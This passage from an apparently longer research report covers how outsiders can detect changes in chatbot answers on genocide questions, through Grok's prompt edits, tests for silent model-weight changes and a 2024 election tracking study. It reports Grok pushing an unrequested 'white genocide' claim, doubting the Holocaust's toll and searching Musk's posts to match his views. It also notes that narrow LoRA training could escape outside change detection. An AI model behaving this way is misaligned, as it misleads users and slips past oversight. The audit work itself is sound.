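Even the date of an edit can be uncertain when a company updates its record by hand. Accounts of a different July edit, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, disagree on the date. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the instruction was in place by Sunday 6 July, while Hansen dated the change to Monday 7 July. An error of one day could make an edit appear to come before a ruling when it came after, or the reverse.

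### The New York Times replay

In September 2025, the New York Times published "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image" (title as given by WBUR, 2025), an analysis that used the old prompts to reconstruct how Grok's answers had changed. The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They sent them to Grok through its API with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, and compared the answers. They asked the questions repeatedly, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, and analysed thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

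The table combines The Decoder's examples with what other reports say about the edits.

| Prompt | Instruction or edit | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Don't automatically defer to mainstream authority or media | On whether the left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are substantiated, and assume that media viewpoints are biased | The left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
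| 8 July | xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line | The number of genders is "potentially infinite" |
| 11 July | Don't "blindly trust" secondary sources such as mainstream media | That idea is "subjective fluff", and there are two genders |
| 15 July | xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | None given |

By 11 July, the prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, according to the Times as quoted by FlowingData, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. heise reports that xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts pushed the answers well to the left, and that xAI reversed the change within days.

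The number of questions that moved each way is fairly weak evidence on its own. More than half of 41 means at least 21, and a third is about 14. If chance alone had determined the direction of these 35 shifts, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time. The pattern by subject is more persuasive, because random variation would be unlikely to move economic answers one way and social answers the other. A single average over all 41 questions would have hidden that pattern. It would also be a poor guide to answers about genocide, which an instruction to distrust the media might affect differently from answers about taxes.

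The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's political instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public version resulted from deliberate editorial choices. That follows only if both versions have the same weights. Even if the choices were deliberate, xAI may not have intended every result. Musk presumably did not want the leftward shift on social issues, and the Times took it as a sign of the limits he faces.

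The wider claim, that prompt edits explain how the public bot changed between May and July, depends on three assumptions. One is that the API used the same weights for every prompt. If it did, differences beyond chance must come from the prompts. But xAI released Grok 4 in the same week as the July edits, so tests on a single model can't reproduce what the public saw both before and after that release. If the reporters instead matched the model to the date, the change between 8 and 11 July could include the effect of new weights.

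An accurate replay also requires complete published prompts. Those for 7 and 8 July lacked the sentence that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts, so replaying them would probably have produced milder answers than users received. The record begins only in mid-May 2025, so no published prompt exists for March, when Grok was already calling the war in Gaza a genocide.

Finally, the API has to behave like the bot on X. The bot usually answers in the middle of an argument between users, and PolitiFact notes that its replies are often under 450 characters. A survey question sent alone through the API comes with no argument to imitate, so an instruction to match the tone of a post may have no effect.

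Other instructions work mainly through search. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Igor Babuschkin said that the company had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk had not been involved. With search off, that instruction would have had few sources to apply to, and the same is true of the July instructions about media bias. To measure how such instructions change an answer about Gaza, a researcher has to run the old prompt and a different prompt on the same saved pages, including news reports of the UN Commission's findings, and compare the answers.

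Even with these gaps, the replay is good evidence that xAI could move Grok's political answers substantially by editing a few lines of text. It is weaker evidence about how much of the change users saw came from those edits. For example, WBUR describes a user asking Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, to which it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer later became "low fertility rates". The timing suggests that xAI intervened, but we can't tell from two answers which part of the system it altered.

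### "White genocide" in South Africa

The clearest documented case of a prompt edit affecting what a chatbot said about an alleged genocide occurred on 14 May 2025. For several hours, Grok kept answering questions on X that had nothing to do with South Africa by bringing up the claim that white South Africans are victims of genocide, which VentureBeat describes as largely lacking evidence. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions questions about HBO Max and a baseball player's salary, and 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) adds one about another player's statistics.

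xAI explained the episode the next day. Its statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, put the edit at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, and called it an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt for the bot on X. The edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of xAI's policies, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's usual review.

The baseball questions served as an accidental control. About two days earlier, the US government had resettled a group of white South Africans as refugees, so there were many new articles online about their treatment. If only Grok's answers about South Africa had changed, those articles could have been the reason, but they couldn't plausibly explain why it brought up genocide when a user asked about a pitcher's pay.

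New weights could also have caused Grok's fixation. In 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude with an amplified internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it brought up the bridge in reply to almost anything. But making that version took far more work than editing a prompt. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that the prompt was the natural place to make a very fast change without regard for its side effects. Grok's fixation also stopped within hours, which fits someone deleting a few lines of text. Together with xAI's admission, this evidence makes the prompt by far the most likely cause.

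It is less clear that the edit changed Grok's verdict. In the baseball reply that Platformer quotes, Grok called the claim of white genocide "highly debated" and described the arguments of people who make it. Under the coding scheme for answers, that is an attributed finding at most. The edit changed how often Grok raised the subject, but nobody had measured Grok's verdict rate on direct questions about South Africa before and after.

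Later that week, Grok expressed doubt about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change. If xAI was right, an instruction about an alleged genocide altered the chatbot's answers about an established one. But xAI published no test of that explanation, and it suited the company to blame both problems on a single unauthorised edit.

Nobody outside xAI can replay the edit exactly because the company didn't release its wording. Grok produced a purported version for the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, but Platformer warns against trusting it. A researcher could add that version to the mid-May prompt and send it to the API with a question about baseball. If Grok then brought up South Africa, the test would show that an instruction of this kind is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that this was the instruction used on 14 May.

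### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

The cause of Grok 4's behaviour two months later is much harder to identify. Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its visible reasoning log showed that it searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict. The search returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel", according to *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views*. Another user reported that Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

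The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the published prompt asked Grok to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy. The prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model had inferred that Musk's opinions were relevant from its connection with xAI, and xAI's with Musk. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok consulted a range of sources and gave a longer answer.

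xAI's explanation was similar. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that Grok 4 reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said so that it could align itself with them. xAI responded on 15 July by adding a line to the prompt. Grok's answers had to come from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

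This remedy doesn't show that the prompt caused the problem, because an instruction can suppress a habit that comes from training. xAI seems to have agreed, since its prompt two days earlier included a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The habit of treating a question about "you" as a question about the company's owner probably came from training. Search then supplied Musk's posts, and the original prompt did nothing to stop this. The prompt may have contributed if it identified the model as an xAI product.

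Tests could have narrowed this down while the same version of Grok 4 was available:

- Running it with the prompts from before and after 15 July, with search on, would show how much the new line reduced searches for Musk's posts.
- Turning search off would show whether it favoured the same side without reading them.
- Giving an older Grok model the same prompt and search tool would help show whether the habit was specific to Grok 4's training.

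These tests might lead to different conclusions about the cause, because the behaviour probably depended on the weights, the prompt and search together. Removing any one of them could have stopped it.

A second prompt edit that July could have affected answers about genocide. It was meant to stop Grok from picking up the "MechaHitler" joke when users asked for its surname. The new text told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own "identity, behavior, or preferences" and to avoid searching in such cases. If "Do you think this is genocide?" counted as a question about preferences, Grok would be less likely to search and more likely to miss a recent ruling, even though the edit didn't mention genocide and the search engine hadn't changed. A replay with saved pages would not show this effect.

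The promised fix to the model also limits how long researchers can replay old prompts. If xAI has since trained the behavior out of Grok, the prompt from early July 2025 will not reproduce it. Old prompts reliably reproduce old answers only on the weights they originally ran with, so researchers who want to study a ruling's effect on answers should run their tests before the company retires the model.

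### What a replay leaves out

Some instructions reach the model only in certain kinds of conversation. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect these conversations and send Claude a reminder or warning. The published prompt for Claude Opus 5 lists six of these messages, including an "ethics_reminder" and one for long conversations, but doesn't include their wording. An answer late in a long argument about Gaza may therefore depend on text that is missing when someone replays only the opening prompt.

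A classifier can also send a question to a model other than the one selected. When someone selects Claude Fable 5, Anthropic redirects questions on some sensitive topics, such as cybersecurity, to Claude Opus 5. The company says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Questions about genocide probably rarely trigger it, if ever, but the name of the selected model doesn't guarantee which model answered.

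Users also add their own instructions. Claude's settings include a memory drawn from earlier chats, a search of past conversations, and stored preferences about tone. A replay without these represents a new user, but may not represent someone who has discussed the war with the chatbot every week for a year.

Companies can also give a new prompt to a fraction of their users first. Suppose the verdict rate is 40% under the old prompt and 20% under the new one, and a quarter of accounts receive the new prompt on the day of a ruling. The average across all users falls from 40% to 35%. A researcher with one account will see either no change or a fall of 20 points, so measuring the average takes many accounts. If the company extends the prompt to everyone two weeks later, the average drops by another 15 points, even though nobody edited the prompt and no court issued a ruling that day.

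## Changes in model weights and how to detect them from outside

Replaying an old system prompt requires the original weights, but outsiders can't inspect the weights of a closed product. The company can replace or retrain the model without changing the product's name. Researchers have therefore developed tests for such changes that use the model's output.

### Five kinds of change

The most visible change in model weights is a new release, in which the company brings out a model under a new name. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested successive releases in four families of open-weight models on 200 questions about trustworthiness. From one release to the next, scores rose or fell by 6.4 to 9.4 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers ran the test.

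A company can also move an alias to a newer snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of programming mistakes, gives gpt-4o as an example of an alias and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 as an example of a snapshot. A developer who uses the alias can get a different model overnight without editing any code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

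Further training is harder to notice when the model keeps the same name. The company may adjust the weights, for example to make the model more careful on political subjects, without renaming even a snapshot it had promised not to change.

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Mild rounding may have little effect on the model's answers. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026) found that small open-weight models showed broadly similar patterns on personality tests at full precision and at 4 bits per weight, but very different ones at 2 bits.

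Finally, the company can change the hardware or software that runs the model. This usually produces only small rounding differences, but mistakes can have larger effects. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

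New releases, further training and switching a model alias to a different version are all model updates, because different weights then produce the answers. Compression is also a model update because it changes the stored weights, although it can't add knowledge of a court ruling. A change of hardware or serving software is not a model update.

Users often can't tell which of these has happened. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Within a year, the providers had retired two of the four models from the first round and withdrawn a third from the access route used in the study. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Either new weights or a change in how the provider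 served the old ones could explain that. The providers promised zero to six months' notice of changes, and in the two cases Facchini could check, they missed their own deadlines.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two samples of text could have come from the same distribution. One sample comes from the API today, and the other from a reference, which can be the same API at an earlier date or a set of published weights.

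In their main setup, the researcher sends 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collects about ten completions per prompt at temperature 1. The researcher then measures the similarity of every pair of completions to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

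If nothing has changed, completions from different samples are as alike as completions from the same sample, and the MMD is close to zero.

For example, suppose a model answers only "Yes" or "No", and says "Yes" 40% of the time before a ruling and 55% after it. Two answers from before the ruling match with probability 0.52 (0.4² + 0.6²), two from after it match with probability 0.505, and one answer from before and one from after match with probability 0.49. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.045.

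To judge whether an MMD value is larger than chance would produce, the researcher pools the two samples, randomly splits the pool into two groups many times and recalculates the MMD for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original, the researcher counts the difference as a change.

In simulations, the test detected compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made) with a median power of 77.4%, so it missed a real change about one time in four. It was much worse at detecting a reduction from 32 to 16 bits per weight. It detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This worked even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, because further training tends to affect output on unrelated subjects too.

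In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those produced by Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

A researcher who has already collected 170 answers about Gaza on each date can run this test without collecting more. But the test compares wording position by position, so a new opening phrase could trigger it even if the verdict rate stayed the same. The researcher would still need to code the answers to find out whether the verdicts changed.

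### Log-probability tracking

Estimating a model's token probabilities from sampled text takes many samples. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens directly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these values to monitor a model by sending it the single letter "x" and requesting one token in response.

The values fluctuate slightly between identical requests because of the rounding differences that also affect answers at temperature zero. The researcher therefore sends "x" several times on each date, ten in the main experiments, averages each token's log probability, and calculates

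S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i on the two dates, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. A token missing from one response is given the lowest value in that response. An S of 0.1 means a typical token's probability changed by about 10%, and an S of 1 means it changed by a factor of about 2.7. Random splits of the pooled responses again show how large S could be by chance.

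To measure how sensitive such tests are, the same researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models and made 58 altered versions of each by training it further on 1 to 512 examples, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher value to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

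The low cost let them monitor 189 live endpoints (a model as offered by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that other companies were hosting. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. But because they had no way to confirm a change, they set a high threshold, requiring S to exceed 1 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Smaller changes at OpenAI could have gone unreported.

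The researchers suspected only one change at xAI, in Grok 4, sometime between July and October 2025. That period includes both xAI's July prompt edits and the suspension of Grok's account on 11 August. The researchers monitored the API rather than the bot on X, so their finding does not establish that this change caused Grok's changed answers on Gaza. xAI did not answer their questions about suspected changes.

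The main limitation is access to log probabilities. The researchers checked OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned them.

### B3IT and nearly tied answers

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues introduced Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the text of the response. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two possible first tokens have almost exactly the same probability.

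A model gives each possible token a score. For two tokens A and B with scores z_A and z_B, at temperature T,

probability of A / probability of B = exp((z_A − z_B) / T)

If tokens A and B have equal scores, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 at any temperature above zero, and each appears half the time. If further training then raises A's score by 0.01, the ratio at a temperature of 0.001 becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and B almost never appears. When one token's score is already much higher than the other's, the same small change has no visible effect.

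The procedure has four steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produce more than one response.
2. Send each of those five prompts 50 times to record how often each response appears.
3. Later, send each prompt another three times.
4. Compare the two sets of responses, and report a change if the balance has tipped.

The simplest rule for the last step is to report a change whenever a response appears on one date and never on the other. With a single prompt and three later samples, this rule gives too many false alarms. If two responses are equally likely, all three samples will match 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³) even if nothing has changed. With ten samples, this falls to 0.2%. The researchers instead measured how much the proportions of responses had changed on each prompt and averaged the results over all five prompts.

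| Method | What it needs | AUC on TinyChange | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Completions of 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | The first token on five border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The B3IT figures come from a later version of the benchmark, with nine models and some even smaller changes, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. On that version, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 on models trained for a single further step.

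The researchers also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which on 29 January had begun redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. The researchers favoured inexpensive endpoints, so these results are weak evidence of how often companies change their flagship models.

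For some models, "Is this genocide?" could be a border input, meaning that "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely answers. A change of hardware alone might then flip every answer at temperature zero, so even a dramatic reversal at that setting is poor evidence that a company has retrained its model on the subject.

### When a test finds a change

A positive result from any of these methods shows that the distribution of outputs for the test prompts has changed, but it doesn't show why. A new system prompt or different hardware can also cause a positive result. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers alter their outputs through undocumented settings, such as rescaled temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts.

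Researchers sometimes attribute a change in output to new model weights without ruling out other causes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports repeating an experiment on the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 a month after the first run. A measure of the model's influence on another AI agent had fallen from an average of 1.18 to exactly zero in all eight repetitions. The paper calls a silent model update the "only plausible explanation", but a new filter or default instruction could also have changed the output. An exact zero every time might also mean that the researchers' software had stopped reading the answers correctly.

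A bare API call can rule out several causes. Suppose a consumer chatbot's verdict rate on Gaza rises from 40% to 55% in the week after a ruling. Over the same period, a researcher puts the same questions to the model through its API, with search off and a fixed snapshot, temperature and one-line system prompt.

If the API answers stayed the same, new weights in that snapshot are unlikely to have changed the chatbot's answers. The cause was probably the product's search, its system prompt or a switch to a different model.

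If the API answers shifted too, neither web search nor an edit to the consumer product's prompt can explain that shift, because neither was part of the call. The weights could have changed, but so could hidden instructions that the provider adds to API calls, output filters, sampling settings or the serving system. Further checks can narrow the list:

- APIs usually report how many tokens went into the model. If a one-letter prompt suddenly counts as 200 tokens instead of 8, the provider has probably added instructions.
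- Some closed models are available from more than one host. A change at only one of them suggests a difference in serving, provided that both hosts run the same snapshot.
- Dated probes can reveal a later knowledge cutoff, which would make newer weights much more likely.

A researcher can also vary the prompt, as *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) did in a study of AI peer review. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting far more of the same research papers than Opus 5.5 did. Across three changes to the instructions, each model's acceptance rate moved by at most 25 points, while the gap between older and newer versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. The instructions alone therefore can't explain the gap. The versions in that study had different names, so the models were already known to differ. When the name is the same on both dates, a gap that persists across every prompt would make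 new weights more likely, but a change in how the model is served could also explain it.

Detecting a model change also requires a baseline for ordinary variation in answers. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) repeated identical prompts about moral dilemmas after a few days or weeks. The answers matched 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Huang ran the models at temperature 1, so the lower figure may reflect random sampling rather than a change in the model. Repeating the prompts on the same day would show how much disagreement to expect. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that even with a fixed snapshot, about 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on individual items flipped between runs when it acted as a judge.

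### When a test finds nothing

A negative result means that the test found no change on the prompts it used. How much this counts against a weight change depends on how often the test misses one. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to have changed the weights or not, and runs Model Equality Testing with 77.4% power and a 5% false alarm rate. A negative result then lowers the probability of a change from 50% to about 19% (0.226 / (0.226 + 0.95)).

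Most further training that raised the verdict rate on Gaza by 15 points would probably change other outputs too. Training Llama on code changed how it continued Wikipedia passages, and a single training step on ordinary conversations changed how models responded to an arbitrary letter. So if log-probability tracking finds no change across the relevant dates, a broad weight change is unlikely to have caused a large shift in answers about genocide.

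A narrow change could still go undetected. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of additional numbers instead of adjusting every weight, and every method that Chauvin and colleagues compared in 2025 had trouble detecting it. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights about 1/250 as much as ordinary training did. A company could use LoRA to make a model more cautious about disputed atrocities while leaving its response to "x" almost unchanged. A filter that acts only on political questions would also go undetected, although it doesn't change the weights.

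The remedy is to include genocide questions among the test prompts. If an API returns log probabilities, a researcher can ask for a one-word answer and track the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which is far more precise than counting sampled answers. Like MillStone's forced-choice results, these probabilities may not carry over to ordinary answers.

### A model on one's own machine

A researcher running their own copy of an open-weight model can rule out a weight change by checking that the weight files have the same checksum, a short code computed from their contents, on both dates. Nobody else can add a system prompt, move an alias or retire the model.

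The researcher also has to keep the rest of the setup fixed, including the software version, hardware and number of questions processed at once, because these affect rounding. For Claude models, *ContextEcho* (2026) lists the API names and data collection dates, because a provider can update a closed model without announcing it. It also records how the researchers ran the open-weight Qwen3-32B.

An open-weight model hosted on someone else's server is not an adequate control, because the tests of live endpoints suggest that the host may alter it.

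If the local model receives exactly the same input before and after a ruling and its verdict rate still appears to change by more than chance would explain, the measurement is faulty, perhaps because of the model that codes the answers. Researchers can also give the local model web pages saved before and after the ruling, with no risk that its weights change between runs.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured ordinary variation with a similar pairing, running gpt-4o-mini through an API and Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine and repeating each prompt 20 or 30 times. A study of genocide questions could copy this design but would have to keep the refusals, which the paper excluded.

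None of this shows what happened inside a closed product. Stable answers from a Llama model show that the questions and the coding didn't change, but OpenAI could still have retrained ChatGPT that week. If the later pages raise the local model's verdict rate by 8 points, they may have changed ChatGPT's rate by a different amount. ChatGPT may retrieve different pages, follow instructions to withhold verdicts, or have training that makes it respond less to opinion articles. Estimating the effect on ChatGPT requires replaying the pages on the model behind it.

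## Control questions and repeated measurement over time

Researchers can't keep a consumer chatbot fixed as they can a local model, but they can ask it control questions that the ruling should not affect. If a chatbot starts calling both Gaza and a Soviet famine of the 1930s genocides more often in the same week, news about Gaza is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Asking every question daily also shows when the answers changed, which may be before the ruling.

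### The 2024 election study

The fullest example of this design is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which put the same questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. The team wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 forms, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Republican" or "Please cite your sources". This gave 12,606 prompts, and they added 32 questions from standard tests. They collected over 16 million responses, according to *Peering inside political AI*, an article from MIT CSAIL, one of the laboratories involved. The team spent about $33,500, on top of $11,300 in research credits from OpenAI and Google.

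The results are a poor guide to current chatbots because the models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are old. The design is still worth copying, especially its three types of question.

| Type | Number | Example | What could change the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | 415 | "Which US presidential candidate do voters believe will handle the economy the best?" | Events in the campaign, or a change to the model |
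| Endogenous | 158 | "Who is eligible to vote in the US presidential election?" | A change to the model, including its election safeguards |
| Baseline | 32 | School mathematics and medical exam questions | A change that affects the model's answers in general |

Some exogenous and endogenous questions covered the same subject. For each of 17 issues, including the Israel-Palestine conflict, the researchers asked about the American debate "prior to 2024" and about each candidate's position in 2024. Campaign news should change only the answer about the candidates, whereas a new rule on how the model discusses the conflict would probably change both answers.

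Eight of the models ran without web search. Perplexity's model searched the web by itself. The other three were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, run again with a Google search tool that the researchers supplied. The researchers also sent the questions straight to Google Search as a baseline. They left out consumer chatbots because these limit the number of questions, and because the researchers would have needed new accounts every day to stop earlier chats from influencing later ones.

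To compare so many open-ended answers, Cen and colleagues converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that roughly represents its meaning. They then measured how far each answer was from the same model's average answer to the same prompt:

distance = 1 − (u · ū) / (‖u‖ ‖ū‖)

Here u is the embedding of one day's answer and ū is the average embedding over the whole study. A lasting change in the answers appears as a step in the distance between u and ū.

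Like Model Equality Testing, this measure doesn't distinguish new wording from a new verdict. It also shows hardly any step if answers change halfway through the study (17 September), because the old and new answers are then about equally far from the average. Measuring the distance from the first few weeks' answers instead would avoid this second problem.

### Three steps and a lot of noise

The offline models' answers changed abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October change has a known cause. The team queried GPT-4o through its alias, which OpenAI moved from the May 2024 snapshot to the August one on 2 October. A *Reminder* (2024) on OpenAI's developer forum had announced the move two days earlier. The October change appeared only in GPT-4o's answers, as expected, so the method can detect a real model update.

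Cen and colleagues found no clear reason for the abrupt change on 24 September. The wording changed only slightly. On the 23rd, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted an exit poll on Kamala Harris and wrote that its figures reflected "a net unfavorable rating". A day later it wrote of "the challenges she faces in public perception". These changes stood out from ordinary variation because similar ones appeared across many questions.

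The offline models' answers varied a lot, even at temperature zero. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had no web access, was asked on different dates for recent stories about Joe Biden. It named his son's business dealings on one date, and classified documents and his age on another. Neither answer seemed to reflect recent events. Claude 3 Haiku varied less. The researchers couldn't identify the source of the variation, though rounding differences on busy servers probably contributed.

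The same data show that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The team compared how strongly models associated each candidate with various traits up to 5 August, the date of Harris's nomination, and afterwards. Biden's scores fell on every trait except "incompetent". The nomination may not explain the drop, because eight of the 11 models had no web access and the later period contains all three steps. Cen and colleagues and MIT CSAIL both warn that the comparison is not causal.

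In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, generated three answers to each question, and compared the results with another researcher's tests from 2024. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4, and suggested that Anthropic may have added safeguards on political questions. That may be right, but the quizzes contained no non-political controls, so the model could equally have become reluctant to state any preference. A few questions about which of two poems it preferred would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

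### The step on 3 September

Cen and colleagues conclude that outside events did not directly cause the steps in the offline models, since those models could not read the news. They suggest that developers may have updated their safeguards. This inference is weak for 3 September.

The step appeared in several Claude and GPT models, and two competing companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day. The team also queried a dated snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than an alias. According to a footnote in the paper, the team itself switched to a different Perplexity model on 3 September.

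The researchers may therefore have changed their own setup, though this is an inference that nothing in the paper confirms. Someone who edits a script to replace one model may also update a software library or alter how the script passes on the system prompt, and either could affect the input to both companies' models. The change in the answers was small enough to be consistent with this explanation. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict vote shares by writing "It's not possible to accurately predict". Afterwards it tended to write "I apologize, but I cannot predict".

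Some evidence counts against this explanation. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no step, and the step was not prominent in questions about the election process, although the same pipeline handled all of them. But Gemini's noisier answers might have hidden a small step, and factual answers leave less room for rewording. Both companies may instead have tightened their safeguards as the election approached, perhaps with a filter or hidden instruction that did not change the snapshot's weights.

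The researchers' baseline questions could help show whether the apparatus changed. If the wording of answers about school mathematics also changed in early September, a change in the apparatus would be more likely. A dated record of the script would be better evidence. Rerunning the models is mostly no longer possible. A *Deprecation notice* (2026) on OpenAI's forum lists GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and OpenAI plans to retire the remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027.

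Anyone studying a ruling should save the full text of every request, record the software versions, and avoid changing the script around the date of the ruling. If the script has to change, running the old and new versions side by side for a few days will show what difference the change makes. Sending the questions to a local model through the same script would also reveal such a change.

### Models with and without search

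If the three types of question worked perfectly, campaign news would produce steps only in models with search, and only on exogenous questions. But two offline models also had steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one around 24 September on exogenous questions but not on endogenous ones, and GPT-4o had one on 3 September. In a model with search, most people would have taken this pattern for a reaction to the news. Control questions are therefore not enough, and the researcher also needs to test the same model with search off.

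The versions with search often varied more than their offline counterparts. GPT-4o with search had a step around 11 or 12 October that the offline version lacked. The web may not have caused this step, since it also appeared on endogenous questions and more answers were cut off around that time. The team had limited every answer to 128 tokens to save money, and the versions with search sometimes used up the limit restating the question. The researchers think this could explain the October step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite result, which they also attribute to the limit. Its version with search seemed to lack the steps found in the offline version because its unfinished answers were so alike.

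The paper is also inconsistent about 2 October. One passage attributes a step in offline GPT-4o to the alias move, while another lists a step on that date as appearing only in the version with search. If both versions called the same alias, both should have changed.

Even without these problems, the difference between the two versions would not measure the effect of search alone. The versions with search also ran at temperature 0.1 instead of zero, used a different prompt template, and could retry a failed request five times instead of three.

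Some of the answers do seem to come from retrieval. In mid-September, Gemini with search cited polls that compared Harris and Trump by name on the economy, while the offline version usually referred to "the Democratic candidate".

### Controls for questions about genocide

The same design can be adapted to a ruling on genocide. For a study of answers about Gaza, the controls might look like this:

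| Control | Example question | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed historical case | Was the Holodomor a genocide? | The chatbot has become more or less willing to give verdicts on disputed genocides |
| Settled case | Was the killing of the Tutsi in Rwanda in 1994 a genocide? | New refusals, or a fault in the measurement |
| Unrelated legal dispute | Was the 2003 invasion of Iraq illegal? | The chatbot has become more or less willing to give verdicts on legal disputes in general |
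| Same subject, earlier period | What was the legal debate about genocide in Gaza before September 2025? | The chatbot handles Gaza differently, whatever the latest news |
| Baseline | A school mathematics problem | A general change to the model or the apparatus |

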